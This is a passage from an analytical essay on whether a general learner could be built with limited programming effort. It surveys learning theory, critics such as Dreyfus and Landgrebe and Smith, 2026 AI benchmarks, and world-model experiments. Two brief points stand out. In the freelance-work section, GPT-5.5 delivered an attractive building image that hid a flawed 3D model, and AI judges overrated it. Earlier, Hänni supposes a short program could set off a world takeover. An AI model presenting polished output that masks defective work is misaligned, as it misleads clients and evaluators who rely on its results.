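### Byrnes's fixed algorithm with many settings

Byrnes accepts that there is no limit to the concepts to learn, the strategies for thinking about them, or the strategies for choosing between strategies. But he thinks there is "a very finite legible learning algorithm that can automatically find all those things", and that the genome builds one into the human brain. He doubts that any mathematics is forever beyond people, except for mundane reasons such as having too few neurons to hold it all.

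No version of this algorithm would be best for every subject. Suppose a learner has seen A, then B, then C ten times in a row. It should probably expect C the next time it sees A and B. It is less clear whether it should expect C after only two repetitions, or after C has followed 72 times in a row and then failed to follow twice. The answer depends on how regular the subject is, so the learner will learn certain subjects faster with some settings than with others. But Byrnes thinks a wide range of settings would work. Nobody found the perfect settings for AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go. Even if perfect settings had cut its practice from 40 million games to 20 million, he says, they would have saved only about 12 hours.

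If Byrnes is right, programmers need to find only one of many learning algorithms that would work. But his example comes from board games, and the range of workable algorithms could be much narrower for a learner that has to understand the whole world. DeepMind's learned rule, Disco103, performed much less consistently with agents and tasks unlike those in its training, so the details of a learning rule can matter a great deal.

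Another commenter objected that nobody has written down the brain's algorithm, and that more evidence helps only a learner that can form the right hypothesis. A chimpanzee could see all the evidence for general relativity without thinking of the theory. This is a good objection to the idea that any reasonable learner will eventually understand the world if it sees enough evidence. It gives less reason to think that programming a capable learner would take a lot of effort, because human and chimpanzee DNA differ so little that specifying what the chimpanzee lacks may not take many instructions.

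Hänni replied that the question should be how quickly a learner makes progress, not just what it could find eventually. A program that checks every possible string of symbols will eventually find a proof of any provable theorem, but nobody would call it generally intelligent. People get faster partly by acquiring new ways to learn. His main example is language, which newborns lack but which is central to human learning. He compares knowing the newborn's algorithm to knowing the laws of physics, which would tell someone little about how stars and mathematicians come about, even though a universe running on those laws would eventually produce them.

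### Building a learner and understanding what it becomes

Hänni and Byrnes mostly agree that people could build a learner. Hänni says that making an approximate copy of a newborn's mind, running on a server at a hundred times human speed, is almost certainly a finite problem. Researchers might do it by working out the structures in a newborn's brain, especially those most relevant to learning. He is also "pretty sure" that there is a 1,000-line Python program that, run on a 2024 laptop with internet access, would start a process that took over the world and led to a technologically advanced future. He doesn't claim that anyone could find this program or understand what it turned into.

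Byrnes and Hänni disagree about how much people would understand once they had the learner. Byrnes thinks a clear explanation of why the algorithm works would be enough for most purposes. Hänni thinks such an explanation would leave out most of what makes an adult good at mathematics. Both could be right, because people can understand how training changes a network's weights without understanding what the trained weights do.

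The programming effort needed depends mainly on how hard it is to build the learner. Parents can have a child who becomes a mathematician without knowing how mathematicians think, and engineers already train language models whose inner workings they can't explain. The machine has to be able to keep learning, as a capable adult can, but that adult knows very little of the mathematics that already exists, so the standard doesn't require the machine to know Hänni's endless future mathematics.

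Understanding could still become part of the programmers' job if the machine learned badly and they had to find out why. It also matters a great deal to people who want to be sure a machine will stay safe as it learns. Hänni thinks this work never ends, because each new way of thinking may bring problems that nobody could have analysed beforehand. A team could therefore finish building a learner and still have unlimited safety work to do.

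### Know-how that nobody can write down

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus raised an older objection in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) and later work. He argued that people make sense of a situation against a background of skills and habits, and that nobody can turn it into a complete set of rules. Most adults, for example, know how to sit on a kitchen chair, a deck chair and a dentist's chair. To capture this skill, a programmer might write a rule about leaning against the back, then an exception for stools, then a rule for recognising when the exception applies, and so on.

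Dreyfus also used the example of betting on a horse race. A gambler normally considers things like the horse's age, past results and jockey. But the outcome might depend on the horse's allergy to a plant growing by the track, or on a quarrel between the jockey and the owner. No programmer could list every fact that might matter, and a program with a very long list would also have to work out which facts to ignore each time.

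The Gradient's *Strong AI Requires Autonomous Building of Composable Models* explains why such lists never end. Situations are combinations of pieces, and the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of pieces. A programmer could describe 1,000 kinds of object, 100 actions and 100 places, but these combine into 10 million situations. A fixed catalogue of concepts has the same problem. Gasoline is a fuel, a physical substance, a taxable item and a cause of climate change, and which category is useful depends on what somebody is trying to do. The essay concludes that a machine has to learn its models of the world and combine them as it needs them.

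Dreyfus's objection is strong against systems like Cyc, whose staff tried to write the background down. It doesn't carry over directly to systems that learn, because a network can pick up a habit from examples without anyone stating the rule. Dreyfus acknowledged this in his introduction to the 1992 edition, but argued that a network would also have to generalise from examples as people do, and that this might require a body and needs like ours. This is a claim about what prior a learner needs. Language models have since learned a great deal about everyday situations without bodies. That counts against the strongest form of the claim, but not against the idea that physical skills need physical practice.

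### Systems that nobody can model

Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI software company, and the philosopher Barry Smith apply their objection to learning systems as well. *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2019) argues that nobody has a mathematical model from which to program human conversation, and that machine learning can't produce an adequate one either. Their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) extends the argument to human intelligence as a whole. They say the brain is a complex system, and that nobody can model such systems well enough to run them on a computer.

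In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) describe a complex system as one whose parts and boundaries change over time, that depends on its surroundings, and in which tiny differences at the start can become large ones later. It is also *non-ergodic*, which means roughly that watching one case for a long time doesn't give the same averages as looking at many cases at once. They illustrate this with a gamble in which each round multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average over all players grows by 5% a round. But a win and a loss together multiply a player's money by $1.5 \times 0.6 = 0.9$, so a typical player loses about 5% a round. If everyone starts with $1,000, then after 100 rounds the typical player has about $5, while the average is about $130,000 because a few very lucky players have nearly all the money.

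The usual guarantees in machine learning assume that a system will meet the same kind of data in use as in training. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never meets this assumption because it is non-ergodic, so good results in training guarantee nothing about the future. They are right that there is no guarantee, but people don't have one either, and a learner can do well without it. The gamble itself is easy to learn. A machine that recorded each round would soon find that the two multipliers come up equally often, and could work out what will happen to a typical player. Landgrebe and Smith reply that real complex systems have no such simple pattern underneath. But a system could have enough pattern for a useful model even if it has too little for a perfect one.

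The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023) develops this reply in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*. He agrees that hurricanes and stock markets are complex systems, but points out that rough computer models are the best tools people have for coping with hurricanes. If these models are good enough for coping, machines can cope too. If they aren't, people can't cope either, so coping can't be a requirement for human-level intelligence.

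Simon makes a similar point about imitating the brain. A model that can't predict where a given hurricane will reach land may still produce realistic hurricanes. Likewise, a machine with human-level intelligence doesn't have to be a copy of any particular person. Landgrebe and Smith accept that a computer could calculate the brain's behaviour if somebody supplied the equations and the starting state, but say that nobody could ever obtain these for its roughly $10^{26}$ particles. This is a serious obstacle to simulating a person particle by particle, but training a network or raising a child doesn't require such a description.

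In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) replies that Landgrebe and Smith show only that the task is impossible in practice with current mathematics, not that it is logically impossible. This reply doesn't help much here, because a bounded programming project can't do something that is impossible in practice. Simon's replies are more useful because they give reasons to think a learner doesn't need the models that Landgrebe and Smith say it can't have.

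### A world bigger than any learner

Richard Sutton, who wrote "The Bitter Lesson", and his former student Khurram Javed also think that the world is too complex for anyone to model fully. They call this the *big world hypothesis* and set it out in a short 2024 paper. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Sutton says it is obvious that the world is far more complex than any agent, because it contains many other agents. A person can't hold a complete model of one other mind of the same size, let alone eight billion. Every agent therefore has to use very rough approximations, and should keep adjusting them to suit the part of the world it is in.

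Suppose a delivery robot has to work in 1,000 buildings, each with its own door code, but can remember only ten codes. It spends 100 days at each building before moving to the next. If engineers load ten codes and then stop the robot from learning, it can open the door at 1% of the buildings. If it instead learns the new code on its first day at each building and forgets an old one, it can open the door on 99 days out of 100. Giving the first robot more memory would help, but someone would still have to enter the codes and update them whenever they changed. The learning robot needs only one rule for storing and forgetting codes, and programmers write that rule once.

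Javed makes the same case against human-made training data. He asks who would create it if all the engineers at the AI companies went on holiday. The question is about how much more human work each new ability would take. For example, someone who wanted a drone to find its way by echoes, like a bat, would need experts to work out what data to generate. Simulators have worked well in some areas, such as driving, but he expects that engineers had to keep fixing them whenever they differed from reality. He would rather have agents learn their own simulators from experience and correct them when they are wrong. Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build such agents, so they have a commercial interest in the answer.

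In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) express the hypothesis mathematically. They place the agent inside its world, as a program running in one part of a grid like Conway's Game of Life, where each square turns black or white depending on its eight neighbours. The grid is infinite, so a finite agent is always smaller than its world, however much it is enlarged. They then define a goal called *interactivity*, under which an agent does well if its behaviour keeps becoming more complex but stays predictable from its past experience. Any agent that stops learning does worse at this goal than it could.

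The proof that the agent is always limited is convincing if the world is infinite. The claim that it must keep learning depends more on the goal. In their experiments, Lewandowski and colleagues measure interactivity by how much continued learning reduces an agent's prediction errors compared with an agent that has stopped learning, which builds the value of learning into the score. An agent with a narrow job in a stable place might be able to stop. The experiments also raise a concern about present methods, because deep nonlinear networks, the usual kind, struggled to sustain their interactivity, while simpler linear networks did better as they grew.

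*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts the big world hypothesis with the *platonic representation hypothesis*, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. On this view, models converge on a shared description of reality as they improve. If so, an agent could train in a good enough set of simulated worlds and then work in the real one without further learning.

These hypotheses differ on when learning can stop, but neither implies that programmers must write the facts of each domain by hand. If the world is always too big, programmers need an algorithm that can keep learning for years, which adds to the fixed effort $F$, perhaps by a lot. According to a summary of a 2023 talk by Javed from Amii, a Canadian AI institute, algorithms that work well when a network has more than enough capacity can fail when the world is too big for it. Javed thought the most promising candidates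 were algorithms that take little computation and never stop learning.

### How quickly rare situations run out

If learning has to continue because new situations keep turning up, it helps to know how fast they become rarer. Suppose we rank infinitely many situations from most to least common, and the probability of the $i$-th is proportional to $i^{-(1+a)}$. Word frequencies in text follow a similar pattern. The smaller $a$ is, the more of life consists of rare situations.

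Marcus Hutter, who designed AIXI, analysed a very simple learner for such a world. The learner in Hutter (2021), *Learning Curve Theory*, remembers every situation it has met and fails on every new one. If $\theta_i$ is the probability of situation $i$, the chance of failing after $n$ examples is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \theta_i (1-\theta_i)^n.$$

Each term is the chance that situation $i$ comes up next, multiplied by the chance that it did not come up in any of the $n$ examples.

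A rough argument shows how fast this sum falls. After $n$ examples, the learner has probably met the situations with a probability above $1/n$ and missed most of the others. The probability drops to about $1/n$ at a rank of about $n^{1/(1+a)}$. The total probability of everything beyond rank $k$ is proportional to $k^{-a}$. Putting the rank into this formula gives

$$\text{unseen share} \propto \left(n^{1/(1+a)}\right)^{-a} = n^{-a/(1+a)}.$$

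When $a = 1$, the unseen share falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$. Hutter's more careful calculation gives about $0.886/\sqrt{n}$, which is 8.9% after 100 examples, 0.89% after 10,000 and 0.089% after a million. Each tenfold improvement takes a hundred times as much experience. Other values of $a$ give very different results:

| $a$ | Unseen share falls as | Extra experience for a tenfold improvement |
|---|---|---|
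| 2 | $n^{-0.67}$ | 32 times |
| 1 | $n^{-0.5}$ | 100 times |
| 0.5 | $n^{-0.33}$ | 1,000 times |
| 0.1 | $n^{-0.09}$ | 100 billion times |

The number of situations matters less than how common they are. If there were 1,000 equally likely situations, the chance that the next example would show a new one after 10,000 examples would be about 0.005%.

Hutter's learner is unrealistically bad, because it can't apply anything it has learned to a new situation. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) replaces situations with skills, such as doing arithmetic or recalling a fact, which a learner can use in many situations. If a network needs a certain number of examples to learn each skill, it learns the common skills first, and its error falls at the same rate, $n^{-a/(1+a)}$.

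They tested this with 500 artificial tasks. In each task, a network received 100 binary digits and had to determine whether three particular digits contained an odd or even number of 1s. Each task used a different set of three digits, and some tasks came up far more often than others, with $a = 0.4$. The network learned the tasks roughly in order of frequency, each quite suddenly, and its average error fell smoothly, in line with the theory. For this value of $a$, reducing the error tenfold takes about 3,200 times as many examples.

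With real data, however, Michaud and colleagues found that language models' predictions of a word usually improved in several steps, as if each prediction used several skills. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives the same formula from a model of how data form clusters, but suggests that networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), Michaud and colleagues' model usually underestimates how fast networks improve with more training. So the table may underestimate networks.

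Learning reusable pieces can help much more than a slightly better exponent. A learner that knows the 1,200 pieces in the earlier example, and how to combine them, can handle most of the 10 million situations the first time it meets them. But rare pieces are still slow to learn. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) studies data built in layers from reusable rules, and finds that the number of rules a learner picks up grows as $n^{1/(1+a)}$, the same rate at which Hutter's learner learns situations.

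### When the programmers have to do more

In all of these formulas, $n$ is the number of examples, not lines of code. Hutter's learner runs the same short program after a million examples as after a hundred. As with Solomonoff's bound, a more complicated world leads to more mistakes while learning but doesn't require a longer program. If a robot gets its examples by doing its work, or a language model gets them from text that people have already written, rare situations require only more data and computation.

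Covering rare situations takes human work when people have to make the examples. At $1,000 per practice task, as before, increasing the number of tasks from 10,000 to a million would cost another $990 million. If each task showed the learner one random situation and $a$ were 1, the extra tasks would reduce the unseen share from 0.89% to 0.089%. Developers can do better by choosing tasks that the system hasn't mastered, but a person or program has to find those tasks.

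A programmer who knew which situations were most common could write rules by hand for the top 110 or so and leave only about 0.9% uncovered, while Hutter's learner would need about 10,000 random examples to do as well. This may help explain why hand-built systems often start well. But the next tenfold improvement takes about 1,100 rules and the one after that 11,000, all written by people. Those people also have to know which situations are the next most common, which gets harder as the situations get rarer.

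Complexity would also add to the programmers' work if some domains needed a different learning algorithm and the system couldn't find it by itself. More examples wouldn't help then, just as more evidence wouldn't help the chimpanzee understand general relativity. Hänni's argument doesn't show that there are such domains, because he thinks people find new ways of thinking using the ones they already have. Neither Dreyfus nor Landgrebe and Smith identify such a domain. The most direct test would be to give one system, with its code fixed, a long series of unfamiliar domains that people can learn, and count how often engineers have to step in.

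## How well do present systems understand the world, and from how much experience?

In 2026 the closest thing to a test on many unfamiliar domains was a set of video games without instructions, and by November the best models could solve nearly all of them. Other tests measured how much useful work models could already do. They show how much one general design can achieve, but not how a system learned.

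### Theorems, software and freelance work

Models are furthest ahead of an ordinary capable adult in mathematics. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the spacing of the prime numbers. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, mentions this proof alongside one from OpenAI about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe a fluid pushed by an outside force. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol had already settled the cycle double cover conjecture, a 1970s problem about networks.

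Nobody wrote a special program for each of these problems. The models learned mathematics from text and practice, then used it on questions that no one had been able to answer. But mathematics suits them unusually well, because people have written most of it down and software can check a proof, so success there is weaker evidence that they could learn to run a restaurant.

For software, the evaluation group METR compares models by their *time horizon*, which *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines as how long people take to do tasks that a model solves half the time. METR published new measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models could finish tasks that take a person about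 a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year.

Some tenfold increases in the horizon are much harder to achieve than others. Fithian analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for the models, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds that automatically graded software tasks are tidier than real work. He cites data from inside OpenAI and Google that suggest much shorter horizons there, and argues that the gap between those horizons and the forecasts is growing.

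The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests a wider range of work. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes its 240 real freelance projects, worth $600 each on average, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Human judges compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. The best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. In November Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

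If two equally skilled professionals did every project, each would score about 50%, or more if the judges called some ties. So 41.3% is closer to parity than it looks, although on most projects a client would still get better work from the professional.

The judges have to be people, because AI judges gave GPT-5.5 almost three times the score it deserved. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a building, but its 3D model was flawed. A judge would notice the flaws only by opening the 3D model and inspecting it.

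Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results as they would a colleague's. The leading models scored 65% on average. A month later Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two newest, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Employees reach that standard partly by learning on the job, which most models still can't do between releases.

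### Games without instructions

François Chollet introduced ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to test what a system can learn rather than what its developers have prepared it for. A player enters an unfamiliar puzzle game with no instructions and has to find out what the controls do, work out the goal, and reach it (Chollet 2026). The games need no language or factual knowledge, only core knowledge of the kind Spelke attributes to infants.

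People could solve all 135 games. The foundation that runs the test had tried them on about 500 members of the public, without selecting for skill at puzzles. To score well, an AI has to match people's efficiency too. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for each level is

$$\min\left(1, \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{AI actions}}\right)^2\right).$$

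If the human reference is 10 actions and the AI takes 20, the AI scores 25%. Under the March rules, the reference was the second-best of ten first-time players, so an AI that matched an average person would have scored well below 100%.

Scores rose from almost nothing to 100% in eight months. The table combines figures from The Decoder, Faisal and ARC Prize's *Results*:

| Model | 2026 | Keeping only its own notes | Keeping its reasoning too |
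|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March | 0.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The two columns of scores differ in what the model keeps between moves. In the standard set-up, it keeps only the notes it writes. In the other, it also keeps its private reasoning from earlier moves, which it compresses when it gets too long. The second set-up is closer to how people took the test, since they could remember their earlier reasoning. It also adds almost no marginal effort, because the same software works for every game.

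The Decoder describes a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which people had built special software, but zero on an unfamiliar game. By September, such software was unnecessary. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

Astra did this partly by building a world model as it played. It invented a compact notation for where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. In a separate set-up that let it run code, it wrote programs to find routes, handle combat and predict patrol movements in a maze game with guards. Another program checked the predictions against what happened. Astra thus worked out the rules of a domain and corrected its mistakes without a programmer, which the optimists' argument requires.

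The games were new to the models, but the type of game might not have been. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public and could have trained it on similar puzzles. Guanghan Ning tested Opus 5 on a private set of puzzle games and found much smaller gains. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move when a game used common mechanics, but it did worse than its predecessor when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. If laboratories prepared practice games for this test, that work counts as marginal effort. However, Ning tested a July model, and the scores more than doubled afterwards.

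ARC Prize doesn't regard Astra's result as proof of human-level general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for at most 110 games, or at least $171 per game, while human participants received about $13 per game attempted. Astra's cost was for computation, so it doesn't add to the programming effort.

### Pictures, physics and small children

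Models have also become good at puzzles made of still images. In each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule and must produce the missing grid in a new pair. GPT-6.2 scores 95.8%. Faisal mentions a much smaller network, with 76 million weights, that researchers trained from scratch. It scored 35.7% on the public leaderboard, well above the 24% that won the previous year's competition. So a network can make some progress on such puzzles without training on internet text.

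Small children still did better than AI models on some visual tasks at the start of 2026. BabyVision, a test published that January, has 388 visual problems that need little language, such as following one line through a tangle or finding the shape that completes a picture. Adults averaged 94.1%. The best model, a preview of Gemini 3 Pro, got 49.7%, below the average for six-year-olds. Several generations of models have come out since, so the gap is probably smaller now. But the result shows how uneven these systems can be, because the same model could answer graduate-level physics questions.

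Researchers can test a network's expectations about physics much as Baillargeon tested infants. They show it two videos, one of which contains an impossible event, and measure which one it predicts worse. Garrido and colleagues at Meta (2025) did this with V-JEPA, a network that learns by predicting hidden parts of videos. It picked out the impossible video in 98% of pairs on one standard test, where guessing would get 50%. Versions trained on only about a week of unique video, less than a tenth of the time Wynn's five-month-olds had been awake, still did better than chance.

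Nobody had programmed V-JEPA to expect objects to continue to exist when out of sight, so its results are good evidence that a general learner can acquire some of Spelke's core knowledge, although the network could watch the same week of video many times. Its expectations may also be fragile. Later in 2025 Meta researchers published IntPhys 2, a harder test with more complicated scenes. People were almost always right, but most models did little better than guessing.

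Robots can already do some physical jobs reliably enough to be useful. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success in November 2026. But sorting parts is a narrow task in an orderly setting, and a human worker would probably fail less often than one time in 25.

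### Looking for a world model inside the network

A system can give the right answers without having learned how its subject works. Several groups tested for this by training networks on small worlds whose rules the researchers knew exactly.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million lists of random legal moves from the board game Othello, written as the names of squares. The training data included no boards and no description of the rules. After training, the network's top prediction for the next move was illegal in only about one in 10,000 positions.

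They then trained *probes*, small separate networks that predict the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the large network's internal activity. The best probes were wrong about 1.7% of the time. Probes on a network with random weights were wrong about a quarter of the time, so most of the information came from training. The researchers also changed the large network's internal activity to represent one disc as the other colour. The network's predictions usually changed to the moves that would be legal on the altered board, even when no real game could reach that board. This is stronger evidence than the probes alone, because it shows that the network uses the information.

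In 2023 Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that a much simpler probe could read the board if it looked for "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. This is a more convenient way to store the position because the network makes moves for both players in turn. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) found that the network works out the board from a large number of local rules, many of which apply only to particular squares and moves. So although the network represents the board well, it has no short general procedure for updating that representation.

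Vafa, Chen and colleagues (*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, 2024) tested whether transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions in Manhattan had learned a map of the city. The directions connected the start and end points of real taxi rides. The transformers nearly always gave a legal next turn. But two routes that reach the same corner should leave the same choices for the rest of the trip, and the transformers often treated them differently. When the researchers drew the street map that best fitted a transformer's directions, it contained streets that don't exist, some of which would have to pass over others.

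The errors mattered once a trip departed from the usual route. For a network trained on the shortest routes, replacing 1% of its turns with other legal ones cut the share of successful trips from nearly all to about two-thirds. Networks trained on random drives did much better. A network trained only on efficient routes gets little practice at recovering from a wrong turn. Transformer calls the evidence from Othello and Manhattan mixed. Part of the reason may be the training data, since random Othello games include many odd positions that sensible players would avoid.

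A third experiment, by Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network could get from the movements of planets to Newton's laws. Astronomers can predict where a planet will go by fitting an ellipse to its past positions, as Johannes Kepler did. Isaac Newton explained the ellipses with a force that also applies to falling apples:

$$F = \frac{G\, m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

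where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are two masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. The researchers trained a transformer on orbits from 10 million simulated solar systems, and it became extremely good at predicting positions. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best matched its answers. A network that had learned Newton's mechanics should have given something like the formula above. This one gave a nonsensical formula, and a different one for different sets of solar systems.

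So excellent prediction didn't produce Newton's explanation, but this doesn't show that transformers can't learn it. In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Ziming Liu and colleagues made three small changes. They had the network predict positions as continuous numbers instead of choosing from a list of small regions, and they added noise to the past positions during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. With these two changes, the network learned to fit ellipses. They then restricted its input to the most recent positions, so it could no longer fit an ellipse to a long history, and it developed an internal representation of force.

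Like convolution, each change takes little code, and none includes the law of gravity. But the people who chose these changes already knew the answer. If every science needed its own adjustments, they would add to marginal effort. However, the idea that the near future depends on the present state is useful far beyond astronomy, so a short list of such priors might cover many sciences.

These experiments used small networks trained on one narrow kind of data, and they tested only what the networks represented internally. A modern language model has Newton's law in its training data and can write a program that applies it, just as Astra wrote programs for its maze. People use paper and computers in the same way. The probes are therefore better evidence about what a network learns from prediction alone than about everything a current system can work out.

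### Words heard and tokens read

A child learns to talk from far less language than a language model is trained on. *AI Learning Efficiency*, an essay critical of the AI industry, estimates that a child hears about 105 million words by the age of four. This estimate is deliberately high, since it assumes 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day, and the real number is probably ten to a hundred times smaller. Llama 3 was trained on about 11 trillion words, more than 100,000 times the high estimate.

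The gap narrows slightly when the comparison is with a capable adult, which is the standard here. Someone who heard and read 30,000 words a day for thirty years would take in about 330 million words, and Llama 3 was still trained on about 34,000 times as many. It also learned far more than one adult knows, including many languages and much of medicine, law and programming. But a person can learn to reason about a contract without first reading a library of law.

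Results from BabyLM, a yearly competition that began in 2023, give reason to doubt the essay's claim that the methods behind language models can't learn a language from only millions of words. Researchers train models on at most 100 million words, about as many as a child hears by the age of 13, or on 10 million in a harder version. One of the tests checks whether a model gives a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a nearly identical pair. The 2023 winner, a modified transformer by Charpentier and Samuel, was right about 85% of the time. That was slightly better than Llama 2, which had learned from two trillion tokens, and not far below the roughly 89% that individual people get.

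Llama 2 did better than the small model on tests of what sentences mean, so BabyLM closes much of the gap in grammar, but not in knowledge or reasoning. The best entries had read the same text many times, and from 2025 the organisers allowed only ten passes. Many teams tried to imitate childhood by starting with simple text, but this usually helped little.

Children may get more data than a word count suggests, because they also see, hear and touch things all day. Gwern (2024), in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, doubts that this explains the difference. Most sensory input is redundant, like the view of a room that hardly changes for an hour. Blind or deaf people miss much of this input, yet they often have a normal ability to reason about new problems. Children also choose what they learn about, which should help, but they may choose to watch the same video hundreds of times.

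Gwern also points out that networks need enormous amounts of data overall, yet in narrow comparisons they often learn about as efficiently as people or animals, as in the experiments with chicks and with a child's head camera. One explanation is that the first trillions of tokens give the network a good prior, as evolution and childhood do for a person. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 support this, since it needed fewer moves than people to learn a game. A trained model can therefore learn a new task from less experience than a person needs, even if its training as a whole was far less efficient.

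### Fifty hours behind the wheel

Florida requires teenagers to log 50 hours of supervised driving before getting a licence. Transformer compares this with Waymo's self-driving cars, which have travelled more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. A teenager averaging 30 miles an hour would cover 1,500 miles in those 50 hours, so Waymo's cars have driven about 130,000 times as far on real roads.

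This exaggerates the difference, because most of those miles came after the cars had learned to drive. Waymo had driven about 20 million miles when it opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in 2020, which is still 13,000 times the teenager's practice. But new teenage drivers crash unusually often. Waymo found in its own comparison, covering 127 million driverless miles, that its cars had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same places.

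The usual reply is that the teenager has already had 16 years to learn about roads, moving objects and other people, and only has to add driving. In an online exchange, Byrnes accepted that comparing only the driving hours is unfair, but argued that no existing algorithm could do what the teenager does even with the same preparation. Matching the teenager would mean letting a general learner spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, then giving it 30 hours of practice in a car with minimal instruction. He thought that if this worked, somebody would have done it, since it would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

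The other person in the exchange thought existing methods might get closer than this. He gave about a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, an algorithm that learns from unusually little trial and error, could use about two years of varied real driving to learn to drive as well as a person. But this version would need more than a thousand times the memory of the computer in a current Tesla. He agreed that some ideas were still missing, especially about how to learn a world model that carries over to new tasks.

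Byrnes has the better argument here. Memory limits could explain why no car company sells such a system, but not why no laboratory has demonstrated one, since there it would not have to fit in a car. Even the optimistic forecast leaves a large gap in sample efficiency, because two years of driving is far more than 30 hours.

Driving also shows how high marginal effort can be. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009. If it employed an average of only 500 people for 17 years, it spent 8,500 person-years on one skill, about four times the effort that went into Cyc. Some of those people worked on sensors, maps and customer service rather than on learning, and much of the software can be reused in new cities. Even so, a seventeen-year-old can learn to drive from an instructor without any of this work.

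### World models and learning from experience

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks that larger language models won't close gaps like this one. His company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to build systems that learn how the world works mainly by watching it and acting in it. LeCun's method, JEPA (joint embedding predictive architecture), predicts an abstract summary of what will happen instead of every pixel. If a video shows a car on a windy day, the network can learn to predict the car's path without having to predict how each leaf will move.

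V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025, is the best test of this approach so far. Meta first trained it on more than a million hours of internet video, then used less than 62 hours of recordings of robot arms to teach it how actions change a scene. To do a task, the system receives a picture of the goal, predicts the results of many possible movements, and starts the one whose predicted result is closest to the picture. In laboratories that were not in its training data, it picked up unfamiliar objects and put them in the right place 65% to 80% of the time.

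Each new task took little extra effort, because nobody had to write a score for it or collect examples from those laboratories. But the system learned from a million hours of video, which would take 114 years to play continuously, and moving a cup is much easier than repairing a car.

Other developers build world models that generate scenes to look at. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 turns a written description into a realistic scene that a person or an AI agent can explore. If such scenes were accurate enough, programmers wouldn't need to make practice environments by hand. Clune thought making these environments would be the hardest part of his plan to automate. In February 2026 Waymo announced a driving simulator, based on Genie 3, that can create rare situations such as a tornado on the road.

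According to Transformer, Genie 3's worlds last only a few minutes and allow little beyond simple movements. The startup World Labs, which makes a similar system, says such generators show what a viewer would see rather than what is really there. A generated city can look perfect from above but become incoherent when someone tries to drive through it. The head of another startup, Odyssey, compares current general-purpose world models to GPT-2. He may be right that they will improve as quickly as language models did, but they would need much more video first.

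David Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is betting on AI that learns by trial and error, without human examples. AlphaZero's way of learning might also work for folding proteins, though its knowledge of chess would be useless there. But deciding what to reward a hospital manager for is much harder than telling who won a game of chess, and nobody can let a beginner fail at the job a million times. Silver's strongest results so far are from games and other areas with clear rules, including mathematics.

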